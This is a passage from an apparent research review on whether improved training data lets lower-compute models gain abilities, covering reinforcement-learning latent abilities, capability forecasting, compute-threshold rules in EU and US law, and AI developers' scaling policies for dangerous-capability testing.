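*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues more generally that overtraining lowers pass@256 whether or not the model has learned anything new, so a decline doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. The paper also reports that a fair number of problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during reinforcement learning.

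This second finding needs a control, because some "unsolvable" problems would become solvable if testers simply sampled the base model again. A model that solves a problem 0.3 per cent of the time has a 46 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 54 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts. Another experiment in the paper avoids this difficulty. Training only on problems that the base model had failed in all of eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems that the base model often solved tended to lower it.

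Several papers try to specify when reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used controlled tasks and found real gains in pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Pretraining covers the tasks in standard mathematics and coding tests more thoroughly, which would explain why Yue and colleagues saw no gain. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

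A model may also gain new abilities by combining skills it already has. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), training a model on simple steps it can already do lets it build longer chains of reasoning that it never produced before. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) says that models may learn to combine skills acquired in pretraining, but that it is unclear whether they can learn entirely new ones. It also cites a theoretical result that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already covers the desired behaviour well.

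*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved, but the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that the result depends heavily on the base model. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability.

### The same training at different stages

The same post-training recipe should help a model more once pretraining has given the model abilities to bring out. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How2Everything* with Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers saved copies at many points during pretraining.

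The task was to write step-by-step instructions for everyday goals. The team took 7,000 goals from web pages, and a language model judged whether each set of instructions contained an error serious enough to prevent success. For example, instructions for selling a share of a jointly owned flat failed if they left out the required 30 days' notice to the other owners. The model's judgments matched those of the majority of human raters 80.5 per cent of the time.

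Chang and colleagues gave each saved copy the same fine-tuning followed by the same reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning added 3.4 to 5.4 points to each copy. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the copy that had completed 10 per cent of pretraining and 20.3 points to the finished one.

The early copies gained less from post-training than the late ones, which suggests that post-training didn't mainly teach the models how to lay out their instructions. Memorized web pages don't explain the scores either. In a separate experiment, the team included the source pages in further training up to ten times, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose by at most 3.3 points.

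The experiment improves on the comparison between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 because all the copies come from a single training run. But later copies had received both more text and more compute, so the result doesn't show how much the quality of the text contributed. A small gain for an early copy also doesn't prove that it lacked the ability. If it rarely wrote a successful set of instructions, reinforcement learning had few successes to reinforce. Measuring pass@k for the early copies would show how often they succeeded.

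### How to classify a case

These experiments suggest a procedure for deciding whether an older model lacked an ability that a newer one shows.

1. Give both models new questions, the same instructions, the same room for reasoning and a few worked examples in the prompt. If the older model now succeeds, the original test was at fault.
2. Sample the older model several hundred times on each question that only the newer model solved. Exclude questions that are easy to guess, and read the reasoning behind the correct answers. If sound solutions turn up for most of the questions, the ability was latent and the newer model is only more reliable.
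3. If they don't, fine-tune the older model on about a thousand examples that show how to approach such tasks but don't supply the facts. Do the same with a weaker model of similar size or an early copy of the same model. A latent ability is likely if the older model improves far more than the control and also does better on tasks unlike the examples. If the control improves just as much, the examples taught the ability.
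4. If the older model still fails, treat the ability as missing for now. Only a larger run on the old data can then help decide between the middle claim and the strong claim, that no amount of compute would have been enough.

The earlier model may lack the ability to solve some problems in a test and only fail to show it on others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems into four groups by how well the base model does on them, from those it solves easily to those out of its reach. A single score for the whole test would not show which abilities are latent and which are missing.

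There is no natural cutoff in success rate between a latent ability and a missing one. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has the ability in a sense, but this is useful only to someone who can run that many attempts and recognize the correct one. A program can check attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, but an expert might have to judge every attempt at a long piece of research or a medical plan, so step 2 is rarely practical for such tasks.

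The procedure also gives no clear answer when a model has the parts of an ability but doesn't combine them. Llama could do the arithmetic that Countdown requires but seldom checked its work or tried another approach. Whether the curated text gave it a new ability or brought out one it already had depends on whether those habits count as part of the ability. To predict what further training will achieve, it is more useful to record what was missing and how much data supplied it.

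Step 3 also requires access to the older model's parameters, or a developer willing to fine-tune it. Google never released LaMDA's parameters, so outsiders can't fine-tune it to find out whether it lacked the 14 abilities that PaLM 62B showed. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities face the same restriction.

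## Can a later, cheaper run show abilities that an expensive one missed, and can this be predicted?

Suppose evaluators test an expensive model for some ability, and it fails even after they have sampled hundreds of answers and fine-tuned it. The following argument gives them reason to doubt that models trained with less compute would fail too.

1. An ability depends on a model's training data as well as on its training compute.
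2. A failed test is therefore evidence about one model trained on one dataset.
3. Developers keep improving their datasets.
4. So a later model may pass the same test after a cheaper training run.

### How well does the argument hold up?

The evidence that abilities depend on data is strong. For example, small models learned a rare task better when examples of it were more frequent.

One model may fail a test that another passes, even if both were trained on the same data. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models learned simple skills, such as copying a string or completing a pattern, suddenly and at different points in training, depending on their random starting parameters. Larger models learned these skills more often and earlier, so the starting parameters probably matter most for abilities that a model can only just learn.

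On the other hand, many training datasets are selections from Common Crawl, so a subject that is rare in one is probably rare in the others, unless a developer has gone looking for it. An expensive model's failure is therefore some evidence that a cheaper one would also fail.

Developers also improve datasets mainly for what they measure. Millidge, for example, expects the older Llama 2 to beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts. Developers can deliberately filter out a dangerous subject too. A later dataset is most likely to help with abilities that developers want, or with others that draw on the same skills.

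The argument concludes only that a later, cheaper model may pass. How likely that is depends on how much compute the better data saves.

### The arithmetic of a cheaper run

In the comparison of public datasets from 2019 and 2025, the newer data had a compute multiplier of 12. If the same multiplier applied to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer with the newer data could match that run with

10²⁵ ÷ 12 ≈ 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

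But a model that only matches the expensive one will fail the test as well. Suppose the expensive model would have needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the old data to pass. A run on the new data would need a twelfth of that, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a quarter of what the failed run used. If passing would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the old data, the new run would need 1.7 × 10²⁵, which is more than the failed run used. So a later run can pass at lower cost only if

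compute needed on the old data < multiplier × compute of the failed run.

The table applies this to three multipliers. A multiplier of 1.5 equals about one year of improvement at the rate measured for public datasets. Most of the older web datasets in DataComp-LM were within a factor of 3 of one another.

| Multiplier | Compute that matches the failed run (FLOP) | Limit for a cheaper pass: compute the ability needed on the old data (FLOP) |
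|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 12 | 8.3 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

These figures are only an illustration. The multiplier of 12 comes from runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of 10²⁵, and the team that measured it suspects better data helps large models less. If the multiplier halved each time compute rose a hundredfold, it would be 1.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP. It could fall below 1, because a strictly filtered dataset may be too small for such a large run.

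The figure of 12 is also an average over ten fairly easy tests, and the multiplier for a single ability can be very different. Rathi and Radford removed the medical tokens from a set of text, and ordinary text had a multiplier of more than 7,000 over the filtered text for predicting medical articles. If the new data covers an ability no better than the old data, the multiplier for that ability is about 1, and a cheaper run will probably fail too.

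A run with less compute will also miss the ability if the ability needs more parameters than that compute can train, as it might when a test requires many rare facts. The saving also disappears if producing the new data takes as much compute as the run saves.

### Why forecasts break when the data changes

Forecasters often predict a model's score in two stages. They first predict its loss from its compute, and then its score from its loss. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a typical pair of equations:

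L = A/C^α + E

score = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

Here C is training compute. The second equation describes an S-shaped curve, and a, b, k and L₀ set its height, floor, steepness and midpoint. Forecasters fit all the constants to models they have already trained. If a later developer uses different data, the constants in both equations can change.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied the link between loss on ordinary text and loss on test questions, using over 6,000 saved copies of models. The loss on a test question is the model's prediction error on the correct answer. For models trained on the same data, a single curve fitted the results well:

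L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that a model could reach with that training data, and K and κ are fitted constants.

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. Changing the model size, learning rate or input length left the models on the same curve. Replacing Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba, which has a quite different design, left them on nearly the same curve. Changing the training data moved them to a different one.

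The results below are for Llama models with 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. C4 is a filtered web crawl from 2019, and this version of the Pile leaves out copyrighted text.

| Training data | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on five tests | Loss on MMLU | Loss on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
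| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models predict ordinary text equally well on average, but the FineWeb-Edu model does much better on the tests. A forecast based only on C4 models would have put its average test loss at about 4.78, which is far too high. The Pile model predicts text best of the three but does worse on the tests than the FineWeb-Edu model. The ranking also varies by test, and the C4 model has the lowest loss on HellaSwag.

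A model can have a lower loss on the correct answers without gaining an ability. The Mamba models' loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, followed the curve closely, but their answers were never better than guesses. The experiment therefore shows that forecasts from loss don't carry over between datasets, but it doesn't show how many abilities those forecasts would miss.

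Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the same link between loss and ability to compare model designs, but only when the data stays the same. They expect research on data to need other techniques. Even with fixed data, some tests are hard to predict. They cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the many different ways scores change with scale as a major obstacle to forecasting.

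### Using fine-tuning to predict an ability

Forecasts are hardest when every existing model is still guessing, because there is no trend to extend. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* describes a way to create one. It models the score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where B is the score from guessing, L is the loss, and E is the loss at which the score begins to rise. The aim is to estimate E before any model has reached it.

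The researchers took copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each on examples of the task. After fine-tuning, scores began to rise at a higher loss, which means that weaker models could succeed. The more examples the researchers used, the further this point moved. They described the movement with

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. Following this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

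The researchers checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from the same series, OpenLLaMA. On four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. To see how far ahead the method works, they left out the better-trained copies and repeated the forecast. On MMLU, it still worked when the first models to beat guessing had 4.3 times as much compute as the best model used for the forecast. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. The paper contrasts this with OpenAI's forecasts, which covered a thousandfold increase in compute but were for tests where models had already begun to succeed.

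The researchers also compared the first and second versions of OpenLLaMA, which differ only in their training data. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, which scored no better than chance on MMLU, they correctly predicted that the second version would begin to succeed earlier, meaning at a higher loss on C4 text. This is encouraging, but it is only one pair of datasets and one test, and a random guess had a 50% chance of being right. Calculating how much compute the better data saved would also require knowing how quickly each version's loss on C4 fell during training.

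The method needs a model already trained on the new data. Fine-tuning the first version could not have shown what the second version's data would do. Better data can therefore take a model beyond the range of the forecast. If fine-tuning a model of 10²⁵ FLOP gave a reliable forecast up to 4 × 10²⁵, a run of the same size on data with a multiplier of 12 would have an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁶, three times the forecast's limit. With a multiplier of 3, the effective compute would be 3 × 10²⁵, which is within the forecast's range.

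A forecast about harder problems also depends on the data. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. The researchers predicted that models trained on the same data would start solving them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained such a model to check. Meta reportedly hadn't optimized the data for code, so a developer who added more code could probably succeed with a smaller model.

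Fine-tuning can still give a useful warning. If a few hundred examples are enough for a model to start succeeding, a modest change in its pretraining data might have been enough too. But the researchers don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up the learning of a new one. They also say fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents.

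### How often do small runs pick the better dataset?

Developers can train small models on several datasets and use the best one to train a large model. Magnusson and colleagues, mostly at Ai2, measured how often this works. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. The datasets included C4, DCLM and variants that left out code, mixed two sources or used stricter filters.

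For every pair of datasets, the researchers checked whether results from small models predicted which dataset would give the better average score on the ten OLMES tests in models with 1 billion parameters. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were right about 80 per cent of the time. By the 6ND formula, each of these small runs takes about 2 per cent of the compute of a large one.

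The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 of the choices were wrong. Some of these errors probably matter little, because scores varied between runs on the same data. For some datasets, the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs of the largest model was as high as 2 percentage points on most tests.

Comparing models of a single size can't predict that one dataset will overtake another at a larger scale, so Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several sizes and extending them to larger ones. None of these led to better choices than the single-size comparison for the same compute. The curves for different datasets often crossed, but real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise.

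How well small models predicted the larger model's results varied greatly between tests. On ARC-Easy, runs with 100,000 times less compute than the full-size runs gave consistent predictions, but small models were almost no help on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems, the small models solved too few problems for their scores to be useful. The probability they assigned to correct programs was a much better guide, and identified the better dataset about 80 per cent of the time. On two mathematics tests, neither the scores nor the probabilities predicted which dataset would give the larger model a better score.

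The choice of dataset can also depend on how researchers train the small models. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, point out that comparisons such as DataDecide use the same settings for every dataset, while developers tune the settings to suit the data they choose. The most important of these settings is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. In a model with 125 million parameters, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the ranking of DCLM and a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates.

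Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets using both small models and larger ones with up to 1 billion parameters, tuning the larger ones separately for each dataset. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates, but above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. The researchers argue that when training steps are tiny, progress depends mainly on whether the training text moves the parameters in a direction that also helps with the test text. With larger steps, other effects can outweigh this.

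A lower learning rate may not correct every reversal, since Wang and colleagues studied only single passes through the data. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating a Wikipedia-based dataset 36 times was better than repeating it 24 times for a model with 35 million parameters, but worse for one with 80 million.

These experiments also used far less compute than the largest models. The biggest runs in *DataDecide* took 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 14,000 times less than 10²⁵. An evaluator also needs more than a ranking of datasets, because a model trained on the best of the 25 may still lack the ability in question.

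### Solutions by experts and records of past runs

When a test is too hard for small models, their scores are all near zero, whatever data they were trained on. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by measuring how well a model predicts each token of a complete solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. A model that can't find a solution may still assign a high probability to the important steps when it reads them.

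Patel and colleagues combined ten measures, such as how often the expert's token was the model's first choice, with eight ways of weighting the tokens. On the 25 datasets from *DataDecide*, the best measure ranked them as well as direct testing, with about 10,000 times less compute. It also did better than the method in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), which needs both the text and the probabilities that the expert model assigned to its own tokens.

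The measures also help predict how a model will improve during training. Patel and colleagues forecast scores over an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of other methods. The fine-tuning method forecasts over only a fourfold increase, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because that method was designed for models that still score no better than chance.

Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, look for patterns in the records of past training runs instead of examining the small models more closely. They gave these records to TabPFN, an existing model that makes predictions from tables of numbers. It used the results of smaller *DataDecide* models to predict the average test scores of models with 750 million to 1 billion parameters, with a typical error of 1.62 percentage points. Removing the dataset's name from the records increased TabPFN's error in forecasting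 loss nearly eightfold.

This method would be of limited use for predicting a cheap model's surprising success. All the datasets in the forecasts had already appeared in the smaller runs, so the experiment doesn't test predictions for new data. TabPFN also underestimated the strongest of the 1-billion-parameter models, which evaluators would most want to know about.

Early results from the new run can improve a forecast. Li and Liu used TabPFN to predict the loss of a public model with about 535 billion parameters after less than 4 per cent of its training. The average error over the next 14 measurements, up to about 15 per cent of training, was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the developers' scaling law. When TabPFN had only the records of smaller models, its error was 0.079. Evaluators who can follow a run on new data may therefore be able to correct a poor forecast during training, at least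 for loss.

Other researchers look inside a model for signs that an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models with the same settings but different random seeds, and recorded when each formed a component that refers back to the previous token. The timing predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models later learned induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. The warning typically came 975 steps before induction, or about 15 per cent of training. The method works only if researchers already know which internal change comes before an ability, and Howe tested it only on small models.

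### Abilities and datasets that do not exist yet

Every method for forecasting a particular ability starts with a task that someone has already described. Fine-tuning needs examples of the task, and Patel and colleagues' method needs solutions to it. They suggest that experts working with AI could write solutions in fields where current models still fail, such as drug discovery. That would extend forecasts to harder tasks, but only to those that someone has thought to include. MMLU, for example, hadn't come out when OpenAI trained GPT-3, so nobody could have used it then to forecast the abilities of GPT-3's successors. Without a test for an ability, evaluators have no earlier failure to reconsider.

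Forecasters also can't measure the effect of a dataset that nobody has built. Once a new dataset exists, its developer can train small models on it and make some of the forecasts described above. Outside evaluators usually don't have the data, so they may not learn what it changed until they test the finished model.

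## Should training compute decide which models are tested for danger?

Evaluators can't test every model thoroughly, so someone has to decide which ones to examine. The European Union and California decide mainly by training compute, and New York will soon do the same. Under such a rule, evaluators could miss a model that was trained with little compute but gained a dangerous ability from better data.

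### What the laws count

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the developer's duties: notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

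A model can come under these rules because of its training compute or because the Commission designates it. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the Act lets the Commission use indicators and benchmarks to decide. A capable model trained with little compute could therefore be covered, but only after someone has noticed what it can do.

The Act's explanatory text includes compute for pretraining, producing synthetic data and fine-tuning in the total. For phi-1, Microsoft's small coding model, adding the compute for synthetic data would double the total to about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is still less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

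California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who releases such a model must publish a transparency report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

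Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For companies that don't know that figure and can't estimate it, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* gives the threshold as a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

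Few modifications come close to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 300,000 times the compute used to fine-tune the s1 reasoning model. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining, and the largest share they know of is 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model. Yet s1 showed that a small amount of well-chosen text can change what a model does. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, also reports cases in which fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities.

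The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any further training by that developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it takes. The developer therefore keeps its existing duties when it trains the model on new data, while an outsider who trains it on the same data may have none.

### What happened to Anthropic's effective-compute trigger

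AI companies have their own rules for deciding when to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment of dangerous abilities whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo such an assessment. One sign of this was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which Anthropic defined by performance on relevant tasks:

increase = compute the earlier model's recipe would need to match the new model ÷ compute used for the earlier model.

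Suppose the last fully assessed model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A new run uses only 10²⁴ FLOP, but its data has a compute multiplier of 12 on the relevant tasks. The old recipe would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, four times what the last assessed model used, so Anthropic would have to run a full assessment. Neither model would reach the EU's threshold. In principle, then, Anthropic's trigger covers models that gain abilities from better data while using little compute, which a threshold based only on the number of operations would miss.

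Effective compute is harder to measure. Anthropic planned to average performance over a weighted set of data from fields such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. An average can hide a large gain in one narrow ability, because the multiplier differs so much between abilities. Anthropic also had no way to convert fine-tuning and better prompting into effective compute, so it required a new assessment after six months of such improvements had accumulated.

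An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024, the company acknowledged that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this margin, because its methods couldn't confidently predict how much a model would improve. It relied on past results and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic removed the fourfold trigger in February 2026, when it left the chapter on capability assessment out of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For internal models that could pose much greater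 risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days from making that judgement to publish the analysis.

The policy doesn't give a figure for "significantly". It still mentions effective compute in an example of what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Fitting two years of that progress into one would mean 81-fold growth.

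In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report that the company rewrote its policy mainly because it feared falling behind less careful competitors and because the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold. Neither reason shows that effective compute was a bad trigger for testing. One advantage of fixed dates is that they prompt a reassessment even when nobody has measured the effect of better data. But between reports, the system depends on Anthropic recognizing a jump in ability and admitting it.

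OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar changes. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase. In 2025, both companies replaced these ratios with broader judgements about which models might have reached a dangerous level. OpenAI's 2025 version explicitly covers distilled models whose abilities increase unexpectedly, so low training compute alone would not exempt a model.

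### Why regulators count compute

Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds largely on practical grounds. Companies plan large training runs carefully, so they can estimate the compute before they start. A regulator can then require security measures during training, before there is a finished model to test. The cloud company that supplies the chips can check the compute figure without seeing the training data or the model's design.

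A compute threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $7 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments, and that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million. But chips get cheaper, so the same threshold gradually covers smaller companies.

They accept that compute is a crude guide to danger. Compute correlates with loss, which correlates with ability, which correlates with risk, but each link is imperfect. They therefore want regulators to use compute only as a first filter, and to decide which safeguards a model needs by testing it. EU law already treats online platforms similarly, requiring them to assess their wider risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

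Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, since a developer who uses less of it normally gets a weaker model. This holds only if everything else stays the same, and a developer who switches to better data can reduce compute without losing ability. They regard gains in efficiency as natural progress, not evasion, but the regulator's compute filter still misses the model.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. If so, evaluators will usually find a dangerous ability in a high-compute model before a model trained with less compute has it. But the lower-compute model may still not be subject to the duties that applied to the first. And if a later model gains an ability from better data that the high-compute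 model lacked, testing the first model gives evaluators no warning of it.

### What compute thresholds miss

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that better data and training methods can increasingly substitute for scale, and that forecasters are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. No government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number.

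One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B on a public leaderboard although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. The gap in compute is much smaller, since training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly five times as much as Llama 3 8B. Preparing a model for the tests can also raise its leaderboard score. The example shows that a model trained with less compute can score higher, but both models are well below the EU's threshold and neither score measures a dangerous ability.

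Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what the thresholds are for, because a first filter doesn't need to measure danger exactly. Later tests can clear harmless models above the threshold, but their reply is weaker for dangerous models below it, since the filter gives nobody a reason to test them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem.

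Work since 2024 has added to the list of exceptions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the threshold may match one above it if users run it with far more compute. This approach has limits, because a model at GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much. Counting that compute toward the threshold would make the rule depend on how people use a model, which a regulator can't know in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that distillation could keep a comparable model below the threshold.

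Regulators could lower the threshold as data improves, but they would need to know by how much. If better data cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 1.5 a year, the rate measured for public datasets, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in two years to keep covering equally capable models. If all improvements in training together cut it tenfold each year, as Epoch AI guesses, the threshold would have to fall to 10²³, more than 40 times lower than at the first rate.

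The number of models above any fixed threshold is rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. It warns that this could strain regulators and burden developers unnecessarily. Raising the threshold could ease these problems, but better data is a reason to lower it.

Hooker recommends a threshold that moves each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, and an index that combines several measures of risk. The moving threshold would keep the number of models to test manageable. But if it were still based on compute, it would rise as the largest training runs grew, leaving models trained on good data with little compute even further below it. The index is therefore more useful for catching those models.

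### Other ways to choose which models to test

Regulators could replace compute as the trigger, or combine it with something else.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ability | Capable models, whatever their training compute | Abilities that have no test or that testers fail to bring out | A short test of every candidate |
| Effective compute | Better data that raises average performance | A large gain in one narrow ability | Baseline models and an agreed set of tests |
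| Developer size | Companies that can afford thorough testing | Small developers with very good data | Little, since accounts already exist |
| Disclosure of training data | Some risky changes before the model is finished | Effects that nobody can predict from the data | Expert review and protection of trade secrets |
| A new data method | Older models that the method could improve | Gains that require pretraining a new model | Repeated tests of many models |

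Measured ability comes closest to what regulators care about. Its main drawback is that evaluators can't measure it until a model is at least partly trained. Heim and Koessler also warn that a developer could adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark to avoid regulation. A developer that tests its own models may be slow to report bad results, especially if they would require expensive safeguards. The tests would therefore need to include questions the developer hasn't seen, and an outsider would need to run them.

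Anthropic's 2025 policy used a short, automated round of tests to choose which models needed a full assessment, and allowed about a month for that assessment. Regulators could control the cost of testing in the same way, since they could require the short round for many more models than they could examine in depth. The short round should include some light fine-tuning, or it may miss abilities that a model has but rarely shows.

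A company's size is a poor guide to its models' abilities if training is cheap. SB 53 uses revenue only to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties, so a rich company with a small model avoids them, and so does a small company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Revenue is a better guide to who can pay for tests than to which models need them. Heim and Koessler suggest also counting a model's users, since a fault in a widely used model affects more people, but that number isn't known before release.

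The EU already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary might show that a developer had bought a large collection of scientific text. But in the Countdown experiment, 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical pages were enough to change how much Llama gained from reinforcement learning. Those tokens would be less than 0.001 per cent of a trillion-token training set, so a summary would be unlikely to include them.

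Regulators with access to the data itself could train small models on it and compare the results with those for older datasets. Such comparisons predict fairly well which of two datasets will give better average scores, but they predict poorly whether a much larger model will gain a particular dangerous ability. Disclosure is therefore more useful to evaluators for choosing what to test than for deciding whether to test at all.

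Retesting older models when a new data method appears would address the problem most directly. After the s1 paper reported large gains from 1,000 examples, evaluators could have fine-tuned existing models in the same way and repeated their tests for danger. But researchers publish new data methods constantly, and no regulator could respond to every one. A fixed schedule is simpler. Anthropic's current reports cover all its public models every three to six months, although its policy doesn't require the company to repeat old tests with newer training data.

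*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds and ability thresholds have different functions and can't replace each other. The evidence on data supports using them in sequence. A fairly low compute threshold would exclude the great majority of models, a short test would identify the capable ones among the rest, and only those would need a full assessment. The EU's threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models could serve as the first step. It would include gpt-oss-20b, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but not specialized models like phi-1, which rules for particular uses would have to cover.

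### Testing for an upper bound

Even if evaluators choose the right model, testing it only in its current form can miss what someone else could later achieve with it. In upper-bound testing, they try to estimate this by training a copy on relevant data to make it as capable as they can in one field, then testing the copy.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss-120b, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI released the model's weights, or parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware could run and retrain it. By the estimate used earlier for the smaller gpt-oss model, training gpt-oss-120b took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold. A rule based on compute alone would not have required the study.

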